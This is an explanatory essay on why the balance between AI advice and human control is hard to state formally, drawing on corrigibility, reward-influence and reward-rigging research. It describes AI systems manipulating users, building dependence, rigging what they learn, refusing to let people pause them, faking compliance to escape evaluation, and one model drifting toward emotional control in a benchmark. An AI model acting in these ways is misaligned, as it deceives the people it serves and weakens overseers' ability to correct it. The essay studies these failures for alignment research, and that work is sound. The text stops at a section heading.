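# Why the balance between AI guidance and human control may be mathematically hard to specify

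## What would a formal balance between guidance and human control contain?

Specifying a balance between AI guidance and human control is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Guidance here means that an AI influences a person's beliefs, wants or options in order to help them. Human control means that a person's own choices decide what happens, including whether the AI continues to run. Most people want both from an assistant. Someone who asks for mortgage advice, for example, hopes to hear things that could change their mind but expects to make the decision themselves. Human advisers manage this mostly by tact and habit, but a developer who trains an agent on a numerical goal has to either define the balance mathematically as part of that goal or leave it out.

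Guidance can turn into manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's own judgement. People disagree about whether manipulation can be defined formally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, notes that specialists often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion but disagree about how to tell them apart in practice. For AI agents, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) finds that current frameworks do not yet reliably distinguish between helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation.

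Researchers have called for a formal treatment for more than ten years. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with correction, and listed four requirements. The agent must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it. They then studied a simplified version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and even there they knew of no goal that met all their conditions. In later work, Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims provable guarantees for a formal shutdown game, and *Corrigibility Transformation* claims that nearly any goal can be turned into one that accepts updates. Both results concern an agent's acceptance of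 correction and leave open the wider question of how far it may shape a person's other choices.

### One assistant, one person, two options

Suppose a person must choose between two health insurance plans, A and B, and plan A is better for them. They ask an AI assistant for help. The assistant can stay silent, give a balanced account of both plans' strengths and drawbacks, or give a one-sided account that praises A and leaves out its high excess (the part of each claim that the patient pays).

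A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Here it only has to name one of the three messages. A reward function assigns a number to each step the agent takes. In this example, the reward is 1 if the person chooses plan A and 0 if they choose B. Nobody knows in advance which plan the person will choose, so the calculation uses the expected reward, which is the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. If the person chooses A with probability 0.7 after a given message, that message's expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

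The objective is the quantity that developers build or train an agent to make as large as possible. In the standard set-up, from which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, also start, it is the expected sum of the rewards:

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

H is the horizon, the number of future steps the agent takes into account. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected sum.

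The horizon hardly matters for a single question about insurance, where H is 1, but over a longer relationship it alone can decide the outcome. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an advisor that can only talk and that earns the user's approval each round. The advisor can either simply answer or send a flattering message that builds dependence. In the paper's smallest example, the flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 at once but makes the user a little more reliant, which adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. Each round counts for 5% less than the one before. If the advisor opens with such a message, the later gains total about 0.097 in a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, and about 0.102 in a 16-round session. So with the same reward function, the optimal policy never cultivates dependence in the shorter session but does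 in the longer one.

### Helpfulness minus a penalty

Nothing in an expected sum of rewards protects the person's control unless somebody puts it there. The natural first attempt is to subtract a penalty:

objective = helpfulness − λ × infringement of choice

The weight λ (lambda) sets how much helpfulness each unit of infringement must produce to be worthwhile. In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) propose a similar formula, in which the agent picks the action that maximises reward plus a separate term for human agency, defined as the future availability of options that lead to well-being. They noticed that simply adding up the options lets a large gain in one offset the complete loss of another, so they multiply whatever remains of a shrinking option by a penalty factor. Someone then has to choose a factor for every option.

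The formula leaves open whose evaluation counts as helpfulness, what baseline to use, how to measure infringement, what value to give λ, and what happens when a capable system maximizes the total.

In the example, the evaluation that plan A is better was stipulated. In practice the evaluation has to come from the person, and the advice can change it. Someone who cared mainly about low premiums may care mainly about private rooms after hearing a one-sided account. Carroll and colleagues point out that once an AI can alter the preferences, beliefs and emotions with which a person evaluates events, the person may assign different rewards to the same event in different states, and the developer has to choose which state to serve.

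The baseline is the course of events that the AI's influence is measured against. In the insurance example it is silence, and Oberman likewise compares against what the person could attain with no advisor. Silence is easy to specify, but it is an odd standard for someone who has just asked a question. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, objects in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that comparing against an inactive AI penalizes even plain true information, since it can change what a person wants.

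### Three messages and two measures of infringement

Set both difficulties aside for the moment: plan A really is better, and silence is the baseline. Let P be the probability that the person chooses A, and suppose that P is 0.5 after silence, 0.7 after the balanced account and 0.9 after the one-sided one. The obvious measure of infringement is the size of the shift from silence, P − 0.5. The score of a message is then

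P − λ(P − 0.5) = 0.5λ + (1 − λ)P

If λ is below 1, the score rises with P, so the one-sided account scores highest. If λ is above 1, the score falls as P rises, so silence scores highest. If λ is exactly 1, all three messages score 0.5. The balanced account, which most people would hope for from a good adviser, never scores higher than both of the others.

Benefit and infringement are the same quantity here, so the penalty removes a fixed share of every gain, and no value of λ can make the balanced account score higher than both alternatives. If the penalty is on the square of the shift instead, the scores become 0.5, 0.7 − 0.04λ and 0.9 − 0.16λ, and the balanced account scores highest for any λ between 5/3 and 5. But it wins because its effect is moderate, and its honesty does not affect the score. A clear and fair explanation that also took the person to 0.9 would get exactly the same score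 as the one-sided account.

So the size of an effect is the wrong thing to penalise, or at least not enough on its own. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, makes the same point about evaluation. It argues that whether influence is manipulative depends on whose interests it serves, so an evaluator who detects influence must also look at the user's own goals to judge whether it is manipulation.

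Suppose instead that infringement is the false belief a message induces. Say the one-sided account adds 0.3 to the probability the person gives to the false statement that plan A is better on every point, and the other two messages induce no false belief. Silence now scores 0.5, the balanced account 0.7, and the one-sided account 0.9 − 0.3λ. The balanced account scores highest for every λ above 2/3.

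| Message | P | Penalty on shift, λ = 0.5 | Penalty on shift, λ = 1.5 | Penalty on false belief, λ = 0.5 | Penalty on false belief, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced account | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| One-sided account | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

This is progress, but someone must now define and measure false belief. Doing so requires a standard of truth, access to what the person believes before and after, and a rule for omissions, since every sentence in the one-sided account may be true. The measure also covers less than the concept it replaces. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, as one special case of manipulation.

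The weight λ also has to grow with the stakes. A weight of 1 was enough to select the balanced account only because choosing the better plan was worth 1. If that choice is worth V, the balanced account scores higher only when λ exceeds 2V/3. When V is 10 and λ is still 1, the one-sided account scores 8.7 and the balanced one scores 7. An assistant with a fixed weight would be candid about small decisions and misleading about large ones, though people would generally want more candor when more is at stake.

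Setting a penalty very high is not always safe either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of AI instances under human evaluation, where evaluators penalise self-directed behaviour and sometimes misclassify compliant instances. If the penalty is weak, self-direction is advantageous. If it is severe, faking compliance or escaping evaluation is more advantageous than complying, because a compliant instance still risks a mistaken penalty. Genuine compliance outgrows the alternatives only when the penalty is between a lower and an upper bound, and for some parameters the lower bound exceeds the upper, so no penalty works. The model concerns selection among many systems, so it is analogous to λ but proves nothing about it. Soares and colleagues found a similar problem within a single agent, which has reason to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed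 if shutting down gives it too little utility, and to cause the press if shutting down gives it too much.

One response is to replace the trade-off weight with a priority order. Nayebi keeps five goals separate and ranks them strictly: deference, continued access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact, and last a bounded reward for the task. In the insurance example, suppose avoiding false belief ranks strictly above helpfulness. Silence and the balanced account tie on false belief, so the balanced account wins on helpfulness, whatever the stakes. But if avoiding a shift from silence ranks above helpfulness, silence always wins. A priority order removes λ, but the result then depends on how infringement is measured.

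### What strong optimisation does to the result

So far the assistant has chosen among three messages, but a capable system can write its own. A fourth message could contain only true statements but dwell on illness and debt until the person is too frightened to think and takes plan A. If P is 0.95 and the message creates no false belief, it scores 0.95 whatever the value of λ and beats the balanced account at every weight. The priority order also ranks it above the balanced account, because the two tie on false belief and the fourth message scores higher on helpfulness.

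Soares and colleagues rejected explicit penalties for deception and manipulation on these grounds. If an agent gains when its programmers hold a mistaken belief, it still gains after a penalty is added, and the penalty gives it a reason to look for unusual ways of affecting their beliefs that the written definition of deception doesn't cover. They thought it unwise to run such a search, even if one expects it to fail. They advised building systems in which the incentive never arises, though they did not know how.

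Current language models show some evidence of this kind of displacement. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in long conversations, instructed models to prioritise a particular result, such as steering the user towards one option or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 moved towards emotional control, which is more covert than openly misleading argument, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed. Because the pressure came from instructions rather than training, and the two models responded differently, the result suggests that displacement can happen but does not show how often it would.

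### Four senses of "hard"

People who call this balance hard to specify may be making quite different claims, and proving one does little to establish the others.

They may mean that a term is undefined. Byrnes reviews the ways he can think of to separate good advice from manipulation and finds none that he could use. His current guess is that no robust definition exists, or none that would help in building an AI, though a better idea could overturn that guess. Even the theorems of Soares and colleagues rely on a stand-in for manipulation, namely an action that gives up some value and lowers the chance that the programmers press the button. They warn that this description is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, an agent that takes extra trouble to make a new subsystem safe, and so reassures its programmers, fits the description without manipulating anyone.

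A quantity can also be defined but unidentifiable from data. Two users might read the same message and choose plan A, one after weighing it up and the other because the message wore them down. A log of messages and choices would contain the same entry for both, and more entries of that kind would not distinguish them. Interviews or a later change of mind might, so the difficulty depends on the evidence available. Carroll and colleagues describe a related problem that more observation might not solve. They found that changing the story attached to a formal example, while keeping every number the same, can change people's intuition about whether the AI's influence was acceptable. The right notion of an optimal policy may therefore be unidentifiable from the mathematical structure alone.

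Inexpressibility is different because it can be proved. Any penalty that depends only on the shift in P gives equal scores to a fair message and an unfair one with equal effects, and changing λ or squaring the shift does not alter that. This result holds for the formalism in question, but a richer one, such as one that also represents beliefs, may escape it. Mitelut and colleagues claim more broadly that preserving agency cannot be an ordinary objective alongside others in multi-objective learning, but they support this with conceptual argument and small simulations, not an impossibility theorem.

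Finally, an objective may be clearly defined, in a formalism that can express it, and still be unsafe to optimise. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) drops the penalty and has the AI increase a measure of human power, defined as people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. The AI does this "softly", meaning that it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action. The paper reports many desirable incentives, but it also lists behaviours that might emerge, including strategic manipulation of people's beliefs and an occasional refusal to let people pause the system. A likely reason for the refusal is that switching the AI off lowers the score if its help gives people much of their measured power.

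## Whose wants should count when the AI can change them?

Advice can change the wants by which a person judges it, a problem the insurance example left out. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. It is unclear which request the assistant should respect. The case gets harder if developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's later satisfaction, because soothing her worries about her health may raise that satisfaction more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content, but when she made the first request she might have been horrified by that outcome.

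### A reward function for every state of mind

Researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP) by adding a set of cognitive states θ. A cognitive state includes everything about the person that affects how they evaluate events. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), where s′ is the state that follows s. The transition function gives the probability of the next s and the next θ together, so the agent's action can change the person as well as the world.

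The paper defines R_θ as the reward function that the best available reward-learning technique would produce if developers applied it to a person in state θ. This definition does not assume that anyone knows what the person truly wants. A bad mood or a false belief can therefore look like a change in wants, unless the technique can tell them apart. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any technique will recover one "true" reward function, because it would need either a correct model of human bias or a person in an ideal frame of mind that nobody ever reaches.

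A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it maximises the expected sum of rewards when R_θ is used to score every step, including steps at which the person is no longer in θ. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. The developer then has to choose a utility function U(ξ), which assigns a number to a whole trajectory ξ, the full record of states, cognitive states and actions. This choice determines which cognitive state's evaluation counts at each step.

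A person's cognitive state, θ, can develop in different ways over time, each with some probability. A policy influences the person if it makes those probabilities different from what they would be under the inaction policy, which is to do nothing. (What doing nothing means for a real assistant is a separate difficulty.) An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person, whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose developers reward an agent only for acting as randomly as possible, and random actions happen to change people's wants. That objective creates an influence incentive, although the agent gains nothing from the change. Some earlier researchers counted only cases where the agent gains by controlling θ and treated the rest as side effects. Carroll and colleagues use the broader definition because they don't think side effects are reliably harmless.

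### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's main example has a user, Bob, with two cognitive states, natural and influenced. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or does nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. Natural Bob gives 10 to a step where the AI does nothing and −100 to a step where it shows him the content. Influenced Bob gives −100 to a step where it does nothing and +100 to a step where it shows him the content. Over three steps, starting from natural Bob, the totals are:

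| Who evaluates | AI never influences | AI always influences |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob, at every step | 30 | −300 |
| Influenced Bob, at every step | −300 | 300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him conspiracy content, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he stopped being one. No policy is optimal for both, so the example is normatively ambiguous.

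The last row of the table adds up Bob's evaluations as he makes them. Natural Bob still evaluates the first influence at −100, and influenced Bob evaluates each later one at +100. With a horizon of 1, influence scores −100 and inaction scores 10. With a horizon of 2, the totals are 0 and 20. With a horizon of 3, they are 100 and 30, so influence scores higher, and each further step widens the gap by 90.

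A defender of this sum could reply that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is really so bad, natural Bob should score it much lower than −100. His score would have to be below −170 to prevent the change over three steps, and below −800 over ten. Carroll and colleagues answer that natural Bob would then be voting strategically, and that influenced Bob could respond by raising his own scores, with no end to the exchange. Adding the two Bobs' rewards makes sense only if they are on a common scale, and the way developers would learn those rewards doesn't guarantee that.

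### Eight candidate objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a developer might choose. In the table below, r(θ, t) is the reward that cognitive state θ gives to step t, and Σ sums over the steps up to the horizon H. Every objective except the last maximises an expected value. The three columns on the right give the optimal behaviour for Bob when he starts out natural, for a man who wants to be a poet, and for a news feed that can show clickbait. Where several policies tie, the table gives the least desirable one, as the paper does.

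| Objective | What it maximises | Bob | Poet | News feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), with θₜ the state at step t | Influence (horizon 3 or more) | Leave alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Σ r(θ_H, t), with θ_H the state at the end | Influence | Push until the last step, then stop | News |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t), with θ₀ the state at the start | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
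| Natural shifts | Σ over steps and over θ of P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × r(θ, t) | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the development of θ as it is under inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |
| Myopic | r(θₜ, t) for the present step only | Leave alone | Push | Clickbait |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ_P, t), with θ_P a state the developer picks | Depends on θ_P | Depends on θ_P | Depends on θ_P |
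| ParetoUD | No single sum: every θ must expect at least as much as under inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one θ and worse for none | Leave alone | Leave alone | News |

Real-time reward is meant to let the person living through a moment be the one who evaluates it. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this objective, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. But as Bob's case shows, an agent with this objective can earn more reward by changing the user into someone easier to please.

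Final reward relies on hindsight, because people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. Carroll and colleagues think it resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, in which people compare finished answers. The weakness of final reward is that it ignores any earlier objections. Even with a horizon of 1, influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone. After a single piece of conspiracy content, the final Bob gives that choice 100, while after inaction, the final Bob gives inaction 10. Flattery in chatbots fits this pattern, since an answer can do well in a comparison by winning over the person judging it.

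Initial reward always judges the AI by the wants the person had at the start, so the AI seems to gain nothing by changing them later. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI first meets him, the optimal policy keeps him one, and if he returns to his natural state by chance, it influences him again against his present wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot could similarly encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that a user endorsed at first but would otherwise have come to question. Relearning the person's wants from time to time may not help, because a locked-in person may ask for more of the same.

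Natural-shifts reward leaves some room for people to grow by evaluating each step using the cognitive states the person would probably have had without the AI. However, it forgoes any improvement in their wants that only the AI could bring about. It can also still lead the AI to influence them, if the person they would have been without the AI wants something that would change them.

The constrained real-time reward objective excludes any policy that influences people's wants, then maximises real-time reward among the policies that remain. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy left is to do nothing. An educational assistant or a therapy chatbot could hardly work under this objective, because influence is much of what people want from it.

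Myopic reward makes the agent ignore the future so that it can't plan to exploit the wants it creates. But some ways of influencing people's wants increase reward immediately, and the agent also loses the ability to plan anything useful.

With privileged reward, the developer picks one cognitive state and judges every outcome by what a person in that state would want. One example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. This approach works well if the developer picks a good state, but choosing the state was the original problem, and in practice nobody can reach the one Yudkowsky describes.

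Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, meaning that every reachable self expects to do at least as well as with no AI. Their example is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher disagree about which career is best, but all of them rank staying stuck last, so the AI may encourage either career. ParetoUD is too cautious in Bob's case, where natural Bob's total falls by 110 each time the AI influences him instead of doing nothing, so only inaction qualifies. A person's possible selves may rarely agree so broadly in the cases where advice matters most.

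### The reluctant poet

Carroll and colleagues adapt the poet from a case in the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their character, also called Derek, has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike that life.

Judged by Derek's initial wants, the AI's best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even though this replaces those wants. Once he is a poet, Derek values each further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because only his earlier ambition counts. One can construct similar cases in which the later self is arbitrarily unhappy. So an objective can specify whose wants count and still lead the AI to change those wants.

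Natural-shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone. Final reward leads to an odder policy that pushes him until the last step and then stops, probably because his ambition then returns in time for him to approve of the poetry.

Parfit examined how this sort of change affects the idea of rational choice. According to Carroll and colleagues, he considered whether people could evaluate their lives as a whole, from no particular time, but rejected this as a practical possibility because every evaluation is made at some moment within a life. An AI that maximises U(ξ) would have to make this timeless evaluation on the person's behalf. Parfit also described a "present-aim theory", roughly the counterpart of initial reward, under which people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to their future ones. Under his "self-interest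 theory", people should do what is best for them in the long run. None of the eight clearly corresponds to this theory, because it doesn't specify which self decides what is best.

### Why changing the horizon does not solve the problem

Influencing Bob brings a benefit only from the third step, which suggests keeping the horizon short. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem that supports the worry about long horizons. It covers DR-MDPs with finitely many states and actions, no randomness in the transitions, and exactly two cognitive states. The person starts in one cognitive state and moves permanently to the other only if the AI takes a particular influence action in a state it can reach.

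Some policy may earn more real-time reward per step, on long-run average, after the person's wants have changed than any policy can earn without ever influencing the person. If its average is higher by a fixed positive margin, real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. As in Oberman's model of an advisor, influencing the person sacrifices a fixed amount of reward, and over a long enough horizon the later gains exceed that loss.

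Bob's example does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because doing nothing returns him to his natural state. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, with average rewards of 100 and 10. The theorem covers only real-time reward, and the influence it predicts need not be harmful. For example, a good tutor whose pupil comes to enjoy mathematics could meet the same conditions.

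The news feed shows what can go wrong with short horizons. A user who trusts the feed rewards clickbait more than ordinary news, but the clickbait leaves them disillusioned, and they give lower rewards afterward. An agent with a horizon of 1 ignores this later loss and chooses clickbait. An agent with a longer horizon takes the loss into account and shows news, except at the last step, when there are no later rewards to lose. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon also gives the agent time for slower strategies, such as building up an addictive habit in the user.

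Lengthening the horizon can make influence optimal and then suboptimal again. In one of the paper's constructed examples, inaction earns 1 per step, while influence loses 10 at each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another example, which is admittedly contrived, influence is optimal at every odd horizon and no even one.

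Developers may not know the effective horizon of their own system either. Suppose a recommender picks each video by predicting how long the whole session will last, and its developers keep retraining the predictor on data from its users. The recommender optimizes only one choice at a time. Yet Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions become accurate enough and the environment stays the same, the retraining converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would have found.

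### Why adding θ to the state does not settle the matter

An ordinary MDP may seem sufficient here, since the state could include θ and a single reward function could depend on it. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to read this suggestion.

If the reward at each step comes from the person's cognitive state at that step, the suggestion is equivalent to real-time reward. It then has Bob's problem, and it can also override wishes that all of a person's selves share. Suppose the person's first self gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and their second self gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Influence leads to the second self, and inaction leads back to the first. Both selves prefer inaction by 5 points at every step. But the real-time sum is highest if the AI influences the person at every step except the last, because the second self gives both actions higher scores than the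 first self does.

The other reading leaves open which θ should evaluate each step, so enlarging the state doesn't resolve the question. The paper also proves that once a developer has chosen U(ξ), some ordinary MDP has exactly the same optimal policies. This MDP stores the whole history in its state and gives U(ξ) as the reward at the end. An ordinary reward function with access to enough history can therefore express any of these choices, and the difficulty lies in choosing U(ξ).

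### Two stories with the same numbers

Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which makes her energetic, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates inaction 10 and a nudge −100. When energetic, she rates inaction −100 and a nudge 100, and she wants the AI to nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

The numbers and transitions are the same as in Bob's story. Yet many people who think the AI should leave Bob alone would let it nudge Diana, because they think her energetic self represents her better. Carroll and colleagues imagine a setting that randomly starts as either Bob's story or Diana's. If both judgments are right, any objective based only on the mathematical structure gets one of the stories wrong.

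The argument depends on a moral premise, and the paper concedes that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. Someone who would leave both people alone, or influence both, faces no contradiction. Another objection is that the model is incomplete, because it should include whatever makes conspiracy content different from exercise. The authors accept that their result depends partly on such gaps. But they reply that developers will find it very hard to elicit everything that matters and turn it into rewards, so cases with the same learned numbers and opposite verdicts are likely to occur.

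In a DR-MDP, people can evaluate what the AI does, but they cannot directly evaluate a change from one θ to another. A richer formalism that allowed this might let Bob object to the way he was changed. The developer would still have to decide which changes of mind are legitimate.

### When an agent can choose what it learns

The eight objectives all assume that the developer knows every R_θ and how the person moves between cognitive states. The difficulties appear even though this assumption makes the problem easier than it is in practice. Real agents have to learn what people want, and an agent that learns while it acts can steer what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when this happens.

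In one example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a goal. Being a banker gives a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, and being a doctor gives a reward of 1 under the doctor reward function. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child asks the mother, because her answer sets a goal that is easier to satisfy. This learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent's policy can change which reward function it should expect to end up with.

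Suppose asking the mother also deducts 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because that earns 9 points (10 − 1) and asking the father earns 1. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker's reward function (10 instead of 9) and the doctor's (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that a learning process is riggable exactly when some consistent relabelling of its reward functions makes the optimal policy behave this way.

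They also trained agents in a small grid world in which money and a stethoscope stood for the two careers. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent went to ask her before collecting the money, even though it already had that information, which lowered its score from 9.9 to 9.5. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it collected the money without asking. Without an answer, its learning rule treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so its expected score was 4.9, although it earned −0.1 by the doctor's reward function.

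An unriggable process, one in which no policy changes the expected reward function, can still have problems. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

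A stronger condition closes this gap. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not alter. Armstrong and colleagues show that developers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by referring to a counterfactual. For example, an agent that must maximise whatever reward function someone will write and put in an envelope an hour from now can write the function itself. If it must instead maximise the function that person would have written if the agent had never been switched on, anything the agent writes is no evidence of what that function is.

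This stops the agent from choosing its own goal, but not from changing the person. The AI cannot alter what Derek initially wanted, yet serving those wants still turns him into an unhappy poet. Armstrong and colleagues also expect that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. Developers who want a guarantee against rigging therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, and people who want to correct the agent's goal as it runs may have to give up that guarantee.

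### Eight failures are not an impossibility theorem

For each of the eight objectives, Carroll and colleagues give at least one small example in which the optimal policy either influences someone in a way that seems wrong or does little or nothing. They calculate the policies but use their own judgement to evaluate them. They say readers may disagree, and they call several cases, including nudges to Diana, hard to assess.

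The paper compares eight candidate objectives, and a ninth might do better. A general impossibility theorem would have to list the conditions any acceptable objective must satisfy and prove that no objective can satisfy them all. The paper contains no such proof and claims only that a straightforward solution may not exist.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people facing such choices take a weighted average of their different selves' utilities. Carroll and colleagues consider this a significant step forward, but they ask who would set the weights and warn that reassessing them at every decision could produce inconsistent plans. Another option is minimax regret, which picks the policy whose largest possible shortfall across all the reward functions is smallest. Carroll and colleagues expect it to fail because it compares shortfalls between selves who may not share a scale,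 though neither this objection nor the one to Pettigrew's proposal is a proof.

Two papers from 2026 build on the same framework. *Constructive Alignment* similarly concludes that once a model includes changes in preference, alignment is underdetermined until someone makes assumptions about which of the evolving preferences should count. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* considers the problem for a population rather than one user. It points out that developers can wrongly treat wants as fixed either by adopting one set of values as a permanent target or by tailoring an assistant to what it currently infers about a user. It then studies how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, differences between people and the structure of their social connections.

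Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that an AI assistant might make acceptable trade-offs even if nobody can define the optimal ones. People regularly help others whose wants are changing, and mostly do it acceptably, without any theory of which self should count. Societies also make collective decisions despite impossibility results about combining different people's preferences.

This is a reasonable hope, but it does not give developers an objective they can specify, and the paper offers no formal test of what is acceptable. This leaves developers with a difficult trade-off. They can have the AI act only where the benefit is unambiguous, which favours inaction, or they can judge for themselves which influence is acceptable, which they may get wrong. In Diana's case, the first approach leaves her on the sofa, and the second requires someone to decide that what she wants when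 energetic should override what she wants when tired.

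## Against what baseline should an AI's influence be measured?

Saying that an AI changed someone's mind means comparing what happened with what would have happened if the AI had behaved differently. Nobody observes the second case, so whoever measures the influence has to choose it. In the insurance example, the balanced account raised the chance of choosing plan A from 0.5 to 0.7 relative to a baseline of silence. If the person would otherwise have asked a friend whose enthusiasm for plan A would have brought that chance to 0.8, the same account lowered it by 0.1.

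Most proposals fit one formula:

influence of π = D( P(V | π), P(V | π₀) )

V is what the person wants, π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the baseline policy, and D is some distance between the two probability distributions. The candidates differ mainly in what they use as π₀.

### Penalising any departure from inaction

The simplest baseline is an AI that never acts. Max Harms, an alignment researcher, used it in a 2024 proposal for a formal measure of corrigibility. He compares the values a person is likely to have under the AI's policy with those they would have if the AI did nothing, and scores the similarity from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). One function he suggests is

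similarity = exp( −KL( P(V | π), P(V | π₀) ) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Harms multiplies this similarity by a measure of how much the AI increases the person's power, which spares him from choosing a weight like λ. He has since withdrawn the full formula because of a fault in the power term, but the similarity term has problems of its own.

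Harms himself pointed out that the penalty discourages an AI from helping people change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes objected that even plain facts would incur the penalty. Harms replied that it covers only terminal values (what a person wants for its own sake), not plans. The AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, though this changes their plan to go there, but it should not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs suffering. Byrnes then added a note that his objection might be overstated.

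The reply works for the closed shop but not for the philosophy lesson. Suppose a student asks for a course on ethics, and the course raises the chance that they come to care about farm animals from 0.3 to 0.4. The AI receives the same penalty as it would for showing the student doctored videos with the same effect. It could also avoid the penalty by teaching the course and then talking the student out of what they had learned to care about. Harms conceded that his measure might lead an AI to do this.

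### When someone else is doing the influencing

Inaction is also a poor baseline because other people keep acting while the AI does nothing. Suppose an advertiser is about to send the person an advert for plan B. The advert makes people care more about private rooms and would lower the person's chance of choosing plan A from 0.5 to 0.2. (Harms's measure compares values, so the choice here stands in for the value behind it.) If the assistant does nothing, the advert arrives and the chance falls to 0.2, which becomes the baseline.

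| What the assistant does | Chance of choosing A | Chance under inaction | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the advert through | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Blocks the advert | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Blocks the advert and gives a balanced account | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Blocks the advert and sends an equally effective one of its own | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The assistant that leaves the person as they were receives a penalty of 0.3, and the one that takes over the advertiser's job receives none. With the similarity function above, the divergence between 0.5 and 0.2 is about 0.22, which gives a similarity of 0.8. To get the same score as letting the advert through, blocking it would have to produce a 25% larger increase in the person's power.

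A request from the person does not change the calculation. If they ask for an advert filter, or any general tool to protect them from outside pressure, the tool would move their values away from the inaction baseline, so the assistant has a reason to refuse. A thorough enough optimiser might even manipulate people on behalf of whoever would have manipulated them without it.

Over longer periods, it becomes hard to tell what the baseline contains. Harms noted that people who own an AI that does nothing would probably switch it off and build another. If that second AI would have gradually changed their values, the first AI is under pressure to change them in the same way.

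### Comparing one step at a time

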